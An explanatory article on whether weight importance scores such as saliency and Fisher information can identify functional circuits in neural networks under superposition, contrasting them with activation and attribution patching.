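# Can importance scores on a network's weights find its functional circuits when features are in superposition?

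## Weights, circuits and superposition: what the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. Nobody chooses them by hand, so a finished network comes with no record of which weights do what, and even a tiny language model has millions of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying how the inside of a network produces its behaviour.

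An importance score is a number that estimates how much a network's output or loss depends on a weight or group of weights. One of the best known is Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in a weight. Engineers have used such scores for decades to decide which weights they can delete to make a network smaller. The question here is whether the scores can also be used to identify which weights work together to perform a particular function.

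Two facts make it hard to find circuits by scoring weights. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce exactly the same function, so a score might reflect the particular setting more than the function. Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions to keep them separate, so one weight can serve several functions at once.

### Weights, activations and features

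A typical layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a second list (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that flow through the layers are the activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list. Activations change from input to input but the weights stay the same, which makes weights appealing to people who want a general account of a network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

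A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Some neurons in image models each represent a single feature, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

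Researchers therefore usually look for features as directions. The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Each feature is a direction in that space, and the point is a weighted sum of these directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly it is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a looser definition of a feature that also admits curved structures, and lists many cases that single directions describe badly. Treating features as directions is therefore an approximation, though most of the work on superposition relies on it.

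### What a circuit is

A circuit is a set of parts of a network, along with the connections between them, that together perform a function. Barez and colleagues define it as a piece of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information from one to the next.

The induction head is the standard small example of a circuit. It occurs in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back. Within these layers, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's.

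Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, which adds to the position of "Potter" the information that "Harry" came just before. At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. The same mechanism worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the network had never trained on and where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. This is good evidence that the two heads run this procedure.

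Neither head can do this alone, because the function depends on a match between what the first head writes and what the second head reads. A list of important weights could well include weights from both heads without showing that one reads the other's output.

### Superposition in a toy model

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for some features must overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to draw.

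The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each one is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a narrow layer with m dimensions, h = Wx, and then approximates the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared difference between the input and this approximation, and it can weight some features more than others. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer.

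A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions keeps only the two most important, at right angles, if the features are always active. If the five are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the network keeps them all, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1, and each arrow has length 1. Then Wᵀh gives the correct value of 1 for feature 1, but it also gives about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. These nonzero values for inactive features are the interference that superposition causes. The ReLU removes the negative values without affecting feature 1. A slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones, but it also lowers the output for feature 1, so the trained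 network compensates with slightly longer arrows. A purely linear network has no ReLU and gains nothing from superposition, so it represents only as many features as it has dimensions.

Sparsity, the fact that each feature is usually absent, makes interference tolerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1 and each present with probability p, share a single dimension. The dimension holds h = f₁ − f₂, with the first feature read from the positive part of h and the second from the negative part. Both readings are correct unless the two features occur together, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, and it remains better until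 p reaches one half. When both features are present, h is zero, so that input can't be distinguished from one with neither feature. In the pentagon, two or more features are active on only about 2% of inputs.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Rotating the axes to line up with the features removes the mixture. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features. The evidence for superposition in large language models is strong but indirect, whereas researchers can observe it directly in toy models.

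### Overlapping features make overlapping weights

Overlap between features in the activations also affects the weights, which makes it a bigger problem for importance scores. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) explains how in a note on "weight superposition". In an ideal, much larger network with one neuron per feature, a single weight would connect feature i in one layer to feature j in the next. When both layers are compressed so that their features share dimensions, that weight becomes an entire matrix, the outer product of the two features' directions. The real weight matrix is the sum of these matrices, one for each connection in the ideal network.

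Interference between two connections depends on the overlap between their source features multiplied by the overlap between their target features. If either pair is orthogonal, the connections do not interfere. They can still use the same entries of the matrix, so a single weight contributes to many connections.

Researchers recover connections from stored weights by computing virtual weights, a term Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. Because the residual stream is only a running sum, multiplying the matrix an early layer uses to write to it by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it gives the direct effect of the earlier layer on the later one. Including the feature directions in the multiplication gives one number for each pair of features, which is the effective connection between them.

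*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the virtual weights in the toy model, which are the entries of U = WᵀW, as a minimal circuit that passes each feature on to itself. Five features in two dimensions give ten stored weights and 25 virtual ones. With arrows of length 1, the five virtual weights on the diagonal equal 1 and pass the features on. The other twenty, at 0.31 or −0.81, exist only because five arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. Size alone is a poor way to identify them, since 0.81 is not much less than 1. The stored weights are even harder to interpret, because each one enters into as many as nine virtual weights, and each virtual weight between two different features draws on four stored ones.

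Reading a circuit from raw weights therefore has two problems. First, the stored numbers mix many connections, and separating them requires knowing the feature directions, which must be estimated in a real network. Second, even after a perfect separation, the useful connections would still sit among others that do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson have now found such connections in a trained transformer. There are also far more virtual weights to examine, since their network has 2.9 million weights but about 331 million virtual weights.

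One response is to train networks that don't have the problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they isolated for simple hand-made tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with few and readable connections between them. At a given size, the sparser networks were less capable. The result fits the idea that dense, overlapping weights make ordinary networks hard to read, but it offers no way to read a network already trained in the ordinary way.

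### Ablation and the change in output

A claim that a weight or circuit matters needs to be tested, usually by ablation. This means removing a weight, an activation or a whole component, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average, and seeing what changes. Ablating a single weight normally means setting it to zero.

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so measuring the change means comparing two probability distributions. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original distribution and Q the one after ablation, the divergence is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For example, if the intact network gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the ablated one gives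 them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.5) + 0.1 · log(0.25), or about 0.23 nats.

KL divergence measures how far removing a weight moves the network's output, whether or not the output improves. The change in loss also depends on whether the output moves closer to the right answer, so removing a weight that pushed the output towards a wrong answer can lower the loss. A method that uses KL divergence can therefore rank the same weights differently from one that uses the change in loss.

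Ablating parts one at a time can also mislead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) consider a case where removing either of two parts alone changes the output, but removing both has no effect. Whether those parts count as necessary depends on which combinations the experimenter tries.

### Selection, separation and invariance

"Finding a circuit" can be split into three tests. A score passes selection if it picks out the weights a behaviour needs, so that keeping only those weights preserves the behaviour and removing them breaks it. It passes separation if it shows which weights serve which function. It passes invariance if it gives the same result for the same function, however the weights encode it.

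A score can pass the first test and fail the second. Olah and colleagues describe a network that has to double each of two features but has only one dimension to do it in. It stores them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, multiplies h by a single weight of 2, and reads one output from the positive side and the other from the negative side. Setting that weight to zero removes both outputs, so any reasonable importance score will correctly rank it highly. But the score is one number that applies equally to both functions. Scoring the weight separately on data for each feature does not help, because ablating it turns an output of 2 into 0 whichever feature is active alone at strength 1.

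When two features share all their weights, one could argue that there is only one function, "doubling", and that the score has found it. This is hard to refute, and Olah and colleagues see its appeal. They answer that the argument is no longer convincing when two features share only some of their weights and need different values for the shared ones. Those cases are probably closer to what real networks contain.

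A weight's ablation score can change even when the network's function does not. Rotating the pentagon through any angle changes the entries of W, but not WᵀW or the output on any input. Suppose that one arrow originally lies along the first axis, so its two stored weights are 1 and 0. Ablating the second weight changes nothing, so its ablation score is zero. After a 45° rotation, both weights are about 0.71, and ablating either one does damage. This also happens in transformers, because one can rotate the residual stream in the same way, provided that one also rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

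### Four views of where to look

Researchers disagree about what to measure. Some think a score for each weight, taken from the gradient or curvature of the loss, is enough to find the weights that carry out a function. Others think functions are visible in activations, so one should first identify features or components there, establish by intervention which of them matter, and only then turn to the weights. A third group, including Braun and colleagues, looks for directions in parameter space. They learn a set of vectors that add up to the network's weights, such that any given input needs only a few of them. The fourth approach measures the shape of the loss landscape around groups of weights, that is, how the loss varies across nearby settings.

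## The case for scoring individual weights

Of the four views, scoring single weights has the longest record because it has long been used to shrink networks. The same scores should also help find circuits. If a function depends on certain weights, damaging them should damage the function, so a score that predicts damage should identify those weights. The strength of this argument depends on what the scores measure, and most of them are versions of one quantity.

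### Saliency

The obvious way to score a weight is to ablate it and measure how much the training loss rises, but this is far too slow to do for every weight. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla showed in *Optimal Brain Damage* how to predict the rise from the shape of the loss near the trained weights, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Suppose each weight θᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ. To second order, the change in loss is

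ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes as weight i moves. The cross terms Hᵢⱼ measure how much moving weight j changes the slope along weight i. Together, the Hᵢᵢ and Hᵢⱼ form the Hessian matrix.

Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had converged, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. They also assumed that the effects of separate deletions add up, which removes the cross terms, and they ignored terms above second order. Deleting weight i means δᵢ = −θᵢ, so the predicted rise in loss is ½θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, which they called the weight's saliency.

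Saliency can rank weights very differently from size. A weight of 0.5 with curvature 4 has a saliency of 0.5, whereas a weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, so pruning by saliency would delete the larger weight first.

The test network read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones first, and random deletion raised it so much that the curve did not fit on the same chart. The saliencies also predicted the size of the rise well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. The prediction then failed, partly because the neglected cross terms had grown too large. When the network was retrained after the deletions, removing about 1,500 parameters caused almost no change in performance.

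Le Cun and colleagues also used the scores to study a network's structure. They charted the scores for an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters and found groups of expendable weights, which led them to remove the second-to-last layer. The squared error on test examples rose by half, but the network classified slightly more digits correctly. The scores had located a part that the task did not need, which is a modest version of finding a circuit.

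The cross terms matter more for circuits than for pruning, because they describe how weights act together. Suppose a network outputs (θ₁ + θ₂)x, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, on an example where x = 1 and the correct output is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, every entry of the Hessian is 1 and each weight has a saliency of ½. Deleting both weights leaves the loss unchanged because they cancel, as in the case Braun and colleagues described, but adding their saliencies gives a predicted increase of 1.

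In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and adjusts the others to compensate, so in the example it would delete θ₁ and shift θ₂ to 0 without increasing the loss. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. But the full Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ for a model with eight billion weights. That is too many to store, so most later work on large models went back to one number per weight.

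### The Fisher matrix and its approximations

Fisher information starts from the model's probabilities instead of its loss. For an input x, a model assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible output y. The Fisher matrix is the average of (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ, where ∇ log p is the list of derivatives of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. The average runs over the inputs in a data set and, for each input, over outputs sampled from the model itself. Its diagonal gives one score per weight:

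Fᵢᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²].

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that this matrix is also the second derivative of the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after a change in its weights. A small change δᵢ in a single weight therefore moves the output by about ½Fᵢᵢδᵢ² nats per input, so the diagonal Fisher measures sensitivity to a small change of fixed size. Setting δᵢ to −θᵢ gives an estimate of the effect of deleting the weight, ½θᵢ²Fᵢᵢ, which is the saliency formula with the Fisher in place of the Hessian.

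Substituting the Fisher for the Hessian is reasonable when the network fits its data well. For the usual losses, the Hessian equals the Fisher plus a term that multiplies each prediction error by the curvature of the network's outputs. This term shrinks as the errors shrink, and the two matrices are equal when the fit is perfect. The Fisher is also more practical because it needs only first derivatives and its diagonal is never negative.

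Many researchers instead compute the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data rather than outputs sampled from the model. The two can differ greatly, even in a model with one weight. Suppose the model chooses between labels 1 and 0, its weight θ is the log-odds of label 1, and it currently gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.1 for label 1 and −0.9 for label 0, and the squares are 0.01 and 0.81. Averaging the squares with the model's own probabilities gives a Fisher of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which in this model is also the exact curvature of the loss. If every label in the data is 1, the empirical Fisher is 0.01, which is nine times too small. At a probability of 0.99, it would be 99 times too small.

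Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already warned that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the Fisher as a measure of curvature. Kunstner and colleagues showed that the two agree at a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data to find it. Large networks rarely meet both conditions. They can fit their training examples almost perfectly, and then the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the curvature generally does not. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two are close either, since in one of their examples a simple classifier with wrong assumptions about its data was right at least 85% of the time, but its empirical Fisher was far from the true one even at the minimum.

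This weakness matters a great deal for finding circuits because the weights behind the behaviours a network performs best can receive the lowest scores. With a squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error, so an example that the network gets exactly right contributes nothing. Because errors vary across examples, this can change the ranking of the weights as well as the size of their scores. Sampling one output per example from the model fixes the problem by giving an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

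Both diagonals ignore interactions between weights. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps some of them. In a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights, the gradient for the weight from input j to output k is aⱼ times sₖ, where sₖ is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that output. The exact Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is the average of aⱼsₖ·aₗsₘ. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output derivatives vary independently, so it approximates the entry by the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of sₖsₘ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. However, K-FAC usually drops interactions between layers, and a circuit such as an induction head depends on weights in two layers.

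### Gradient variance and Adam's running average

Gradient variance looks like a different kind of score. It measures how much a weight's slope varies from one example to another, and a weight with very different slopes on different examples might seem to be doing something specific. But the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

Var(gᵢ) = E[gᵢ²] − (E[gᵢ])².

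The first term on the right is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The second is zero at a minimum of the loss, where the slopes on different examples cancel. If a weight has slopes of 2, −2, 1 and −1 on four examples, both the variance and the empirical Fisher are 2.5. If it has a slope of 3 on all four, the network is not at a minimum, and the variance is 0 while the empirical Fisher is 9.

So a researcher who finds that both scores are high for the same weights in a fully trained network has measured the same thing twice. The scores can differ on data outside the training set, because a model at a minimum of its training loss may not be at a minimum of the loss on a small set of new examples. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that gradient noise, rather than curvature, may explain why methods based on the empirical Fisher work in practice, and that the name "empirical Fisher" may be a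 historical mistake.

A third version of the same number is available at the end of almost any training run. Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to adjust the size of its steps. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested whether this average can replace the empirical Fisher. Adam averages the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring, whereas the empirical Fisher squares each example's gradient before averaging. Near a minimum, this difference mostly changes the scale, because the expected square of a batch average is the variance divided by the batch size. Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier values of the weights. At Adam's default setting, a gradient's contribution falls to about 37% of its initial value after 1,000 further steps.

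In six experiments, covering uses such as pruning, merging models and preventing forgetting, the recycled average performed about as well as the empirical Fisher. When Li and colleagues removed 75% of an image classifier's weights in one of these experiments, the recycled average did slightly worse than the empirical Fisher, and both did far better than random pruning. For one experiment on merging language models, computing the empirical Fisher took about eight hours, while loading Adam's averages took less than a tenth of a second.

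The result shows that a crude estimate is good enough for these engineering uses. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right in detail, since random pruning is an easy baseline that Le Cun and colleagues had beaten decades earlier. A task that can be done with such a rough substitute is also not a good test of which particular weights should rank highest.

### Protecting what a network has learned

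Work on catastrophic forgetting provides better evidence that the scores track a task. A network that learns one task and then trains on a second usually loses the first. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, counters this by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of the weight after the old task, Fᵢᵢ is its diagonal Fisher on the old task's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps weights with high scores close to their old values and leaves the rest free to move. Apart from λ and the missing cross terms, it is the estimated KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs on the old task.

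Li and colleagues tried this on a series of ten image tasks. Average accuracy was 76.0% with the empirical Fisher and 75.3% with Adam's average after they had adjusted its scale. Both did significantly better than a penalty that held every weight equally, so the scores contain information about which weights the old tasks need.

That is evidence for selection, the first of the three tests, but it doesn't settle separation. In the usual version for several tasks, the method adds each new task's scores to a running total, so a weight's stored number no longer shows which task made it important. Preventing forgetting doesn't require knowing this. The method also doesn't show that stable weights have functions, because it stabilizes weights that already have high scores.

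Two rival methods with independent starting points appeared to support the Fisher. Synaptic Intelligence scores weights during training. At each step, it multiplies the loss's slope with respect to a weight by the distance the weight moves, which gives that weight's share of the fall in loss. It adds up these shares over the run and divides the total by the weight's squared net movement plus a small constant. Memory Aware Synapses scores weights after training and uses no labels. It measures how strongly the sum of the network's squared output probabilities responds to a small change in each weight.

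*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found that the three methods, despite their different motivations, are largely the same. Agreement among them on which weights matter would therefore support scoring much less than agreement among distinct methods would. The published version, *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, appeared in 2022.

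The argument about Synaptic Intelligence depends on an error in how the method estimates the slope. Computing the true slope g at every step would be too slow, so the method uses an estimate from a small batch, g + σ, where σ is random noise. The training algorithm has just used the same batch to move the weight, so the noise affects both the slope estimate and the weight's movement. The score multiplies the two, which produces a σ² term that is always positive and doesn't average out. In Benzing's experiments, this term was five to six times as large as the part the method was meant to measure. When Adam trains the network, it divides each step by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients. The sum of squared gradients divided by √v is roughly proportional to v/√v, or √v, so the score is close to the square root of an approximate Fisher.

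Benzing checked this by splitting the score in two. On Split CIFAR, a series of image tasks, the original method reached an average accuracy of 74.4%. A corrected version, which used separate batches for the two factors to measure the intended quantity, reached 72.5%, while a version containing only the noise reached 75.1%. The theory also implied that larger batches would harm Synaptic Intelligence because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy fell to 70.0%. Benzing's own method, which estimates the square root of the Fisher directly and uses a better approximation than v when batches are large, reached 74.4%.

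The Memory Aware Synapses score is also related to the Fisher, through a shorter derivation. When a network is confident, one output dominates the sum of squared outputs, and the score becomes roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient, E|g|. If gradients are approximately normal with a mean near zero, E|g| is proportional to √E[g²], the square root of the Fisher. The measured correlation between the score and √E[g²] was around 0.9 on one set of tasks and close to 1 on the other.

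Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the scores, so the three methods are nearly interchangeable for picking out the highest-scoring weights, and agreement among them adds little evidence. However, the correlation for Synaptic Intelligence dropped noticeably on later Split CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty was also affecting the gradients.

### From important weights to functions

Pruning and forgetting concern a network's performance on a whole task. To connect scores with functions, researchers need to pick out weights for one ability and test how changing them affects that ability and others.

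Fine-tuning, which trains a general model further on a particular task, is a convenient case because the weights before and after are both available, so one can look for the changed weights that carry the new skill. Sung and colleagues devised a test of this kind in 2021, and Li and colleagues repeated it on BERT-Large, a language model with about 340 million weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of nine language tasks, kept the half of the weights with the highest scores and reset the rest to their values before fine-tuning. Scoring with the empirical Fisher and with Adam's average gave almost the same performance, and both did better than keeping a random half.

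This tests whether the selected weights are sufficient, given an underlying general model, whereas deletion tests whether they are necessary. But half of BERT-Large is about 170 million weights, which is too many to call a circuit. Each skill also had its own copy of the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would pick different weights for different skills within one network.

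Some evidence suggests that the scores vary with the task. A method called Task2Vec averages the scores within each group of weights, such as a matrix, and uses the resulting list as a fingerprint of the task. Li and colleagues computed fingerprints for 22 language data sets and used them to predict which data set would be best to train on before another. This worked better than choosing the largest data set. So the scores carry information about a task, but this evidence concerns whole matrices rather than individual weights, and similar fingerprints might reflect similar text as much as shared mechanisms.

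Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, interpret differences in the scores of individual weights. They train image classifiers on several domains, or sources of images with different characteristics, and score each weight separately in each domain. The score is the weight's variance times the average squared derivative of the output, and that average is proportional to the diagonal Fisher. If a weight's score differs greatly between domains, they infer that the weight has learned something specific to one of them, and they penalize it during training. The method beat its competitors, with an average accuracy of 66.7% on unseen domains. This result only weakly supports their interpretation, because penalizing uneven sensitivity could improve accuracy even if no individual weight had learned something specific to one domain.

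The most striking result comes from *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which looked for weights behind theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. In a typical test, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, and the model has to complete a sentence about what the character thinks is inside.

To select weights, they first computed the diagonal of the empirical Fisher on a set of theory-of-mind stories, using only the loss on the final word or word fragment of each story, and marked the highest-scoring weights in every matrix. Damaging all of these weights also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they scored the weights again on general web text and dropped any marked weight that was among the top scorers there too. They damaged the remaining weights by setting each one to the average of the unselected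 weights in its matrix.

They tried 25 cut-offs for each model, from 0.0002% to 0.005% of the weights in each matrix, and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind performance the most. For the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, this meant damaging at most about 240,000 weights. The table gives average accuracy on the theory-of-mind tests for five of the fifteen models, and their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

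| Model | Cut-off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.003% | 61.7% | 49.0% | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0004% | 60.6% | 50.9% | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004% | 66.9% | 43.4% | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.0026% | 38.3% | 38.1% | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.0004% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 7.77 | 7.67 |

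All the models except Jamba use rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of the activations to give attention heads the distance between two tokens. Thirteen of these fourteen models lost between 6 and 23 percentage points. As a control, Wu and colleagues damaged equal numbers of randomly chosen weights, which had virtually no effect.

The experiment is good evidence that the selected weights are necessary. Removing these few weights does a lot of damage, while removing random ones does none, which is hard to explain unless the scores found something the models rely on. Reporting only the most damaging of 25 cut-offs exaggerates the size of the effect, but the effect is probably real.

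Several of the study's results suggest that the weights are not specific to theory of mind. The damaged models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, which requires no understanding of anyone's beliefs. Most also scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The theory-of-mind tests also include control stories in which the character knows the truth. On the chocolate-and-popcorn stories, Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed when the character held a false belief (from 68.5% to 67.0%) but fell from 94.5% to 69.0% when somebody had told the character what was in the bag. A model that had lost only its ability to understand false beliefs would show the opposite pattern.

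Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism that fits these results. Many of the selected weights lie in the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, and they affect the parts of the activations that carry the strongest position signal. Damaging these weights disrupts a common pattern in which attention heads place spare attention on the first token of the text. On this account, the weights help the model track where things are in a passage, which many tasks require besides understanding theory-of-mind stories. Jamba doesn't use rotary position embedding and showed no damage, which is consistent with the explanation, but it is a single model with a very different architecture.

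The two-step selection rule doesn't solve the problem either. Subtracting the top scorers on web text removes the weights that matter most to average prediction, but it can leave weights that matter to every task involving careful reading, because such tasks make up a small part of web text. The empirical Fisher adds a further distortion because it gives the most influence to the stories on which the model does worst.

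The scores also don't show how the selected weights work together. Wu and colleagues justify ignoring the cross terms by sampling 100 weights at a time from each matrix and finding that the diagonal entries are orders of magnitude larger than the cross terms. But in one of Llama 3's larger attention matrices, a 0.003% cut-off selects about 500 weights, which form roughly 125,000 pairs. Small cross terms could add up to a large effect across that many pairs, and a random sample is weak evidence about interactions among the highest-scoring weights.

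Random weights are also the wrong comparison for a claim about specificity, because damaging weights chosen by almost any rule that finds sensitive ones would do more harm. A more informative control would use the same rule to select an equal number of weights for each of several other abilities, such as arithmetic or translation, and damage each set separately. If the scores find weights specific to one function, damaging each set should harm its own ability much more than the others. If they find weights that many abilities share, the sets should overlap heavily, and damaging any of them should harm all the abilities to a similar degree.

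## The case for finding circuits in activations

Damaging a weight harms everything that uses it, which is why the theory-of-mind experiment could not isolate one ability. Other researchers look for circuits in activations instead. A weight affects the output only through the activations it helps to compute, and those differ from one input to the next. On this view, describing a circuit means claiming that particular activations cause a particular output for a certain kind of input. Researchers test the claim by changing those activations and seeing what happens to the output, and they examine the weights afterwards.

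*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates an advantage of working with activations, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The activations carry several facts at once, including that the text is in English, names a landmark and is about a location. Ablating an activation hurts performance if the model needs any of these facts. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

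### Activation patching

This kind of replacement is called activation patching. Much of the research on it uses the indirect-object task, in which a model reads that Mary and John went to a store, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "Mary". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which the second "John" becomes a third name, such as "Sally". The model then finds "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The experiment goes as follows:

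1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved value. Let everything after it recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference and repeat for the next component.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If replacing one head's output lowers it to 1, the replacement removes three quarters of the model's preference for "Mary". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it also detects components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

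The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. For example, in the clean prompt "John and Mary … John", the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing the prompt to "John and Mary … Mary" makes the answer John, the first name, so both the answer and its position change. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" also makes the answer John, but John is now the second name, so the position stays the same. A head that matters under the first change but not the second is probably tracking position.

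The result also depends on the direction of the replacement. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either signal is enough, corrupting one has no effect, and restoring one repairs the output.

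Real models contain backups of this second kind. In the language model GPT-2 small, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of only 0.14 for the name movers in ordinary patching, against 0.74 for their backups. Holding later components at their clean values during patching, so that they could not compensate, changed the effects to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Patching components one at a time therefore has the same weakness as saliency without its cross terms.

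The usual way to test a proposed circuit as a whole is to replace everything outside it with corrupted activations and compute its faithfulness, (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the metric for the circuit and b and b′ are the metric for the full model on the clean and corrupted prompts. With the numbers above, a circuit that keeps a logit difference of 3.4 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the model's connections.

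### Attribution patching

Patching every connection separately takes a lot of compute. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections (edges) between its components, and each needs its own run on every prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge at once.

Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a. If the change in a is small, M is close to a straight line, so

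M(a_corrupt) − M(a_clean) ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∇M(a_clean).

Activation patching measures the left side. For the right side, one run on each prompt gives the two activations, and one backward pass through the clean run gives the gradient for every component. The version for edges relies on a component's input being the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Corrupting the edge from u to v adds the change in u's output to v's input, so the estimate multiplies that change by the gradient at v's input.

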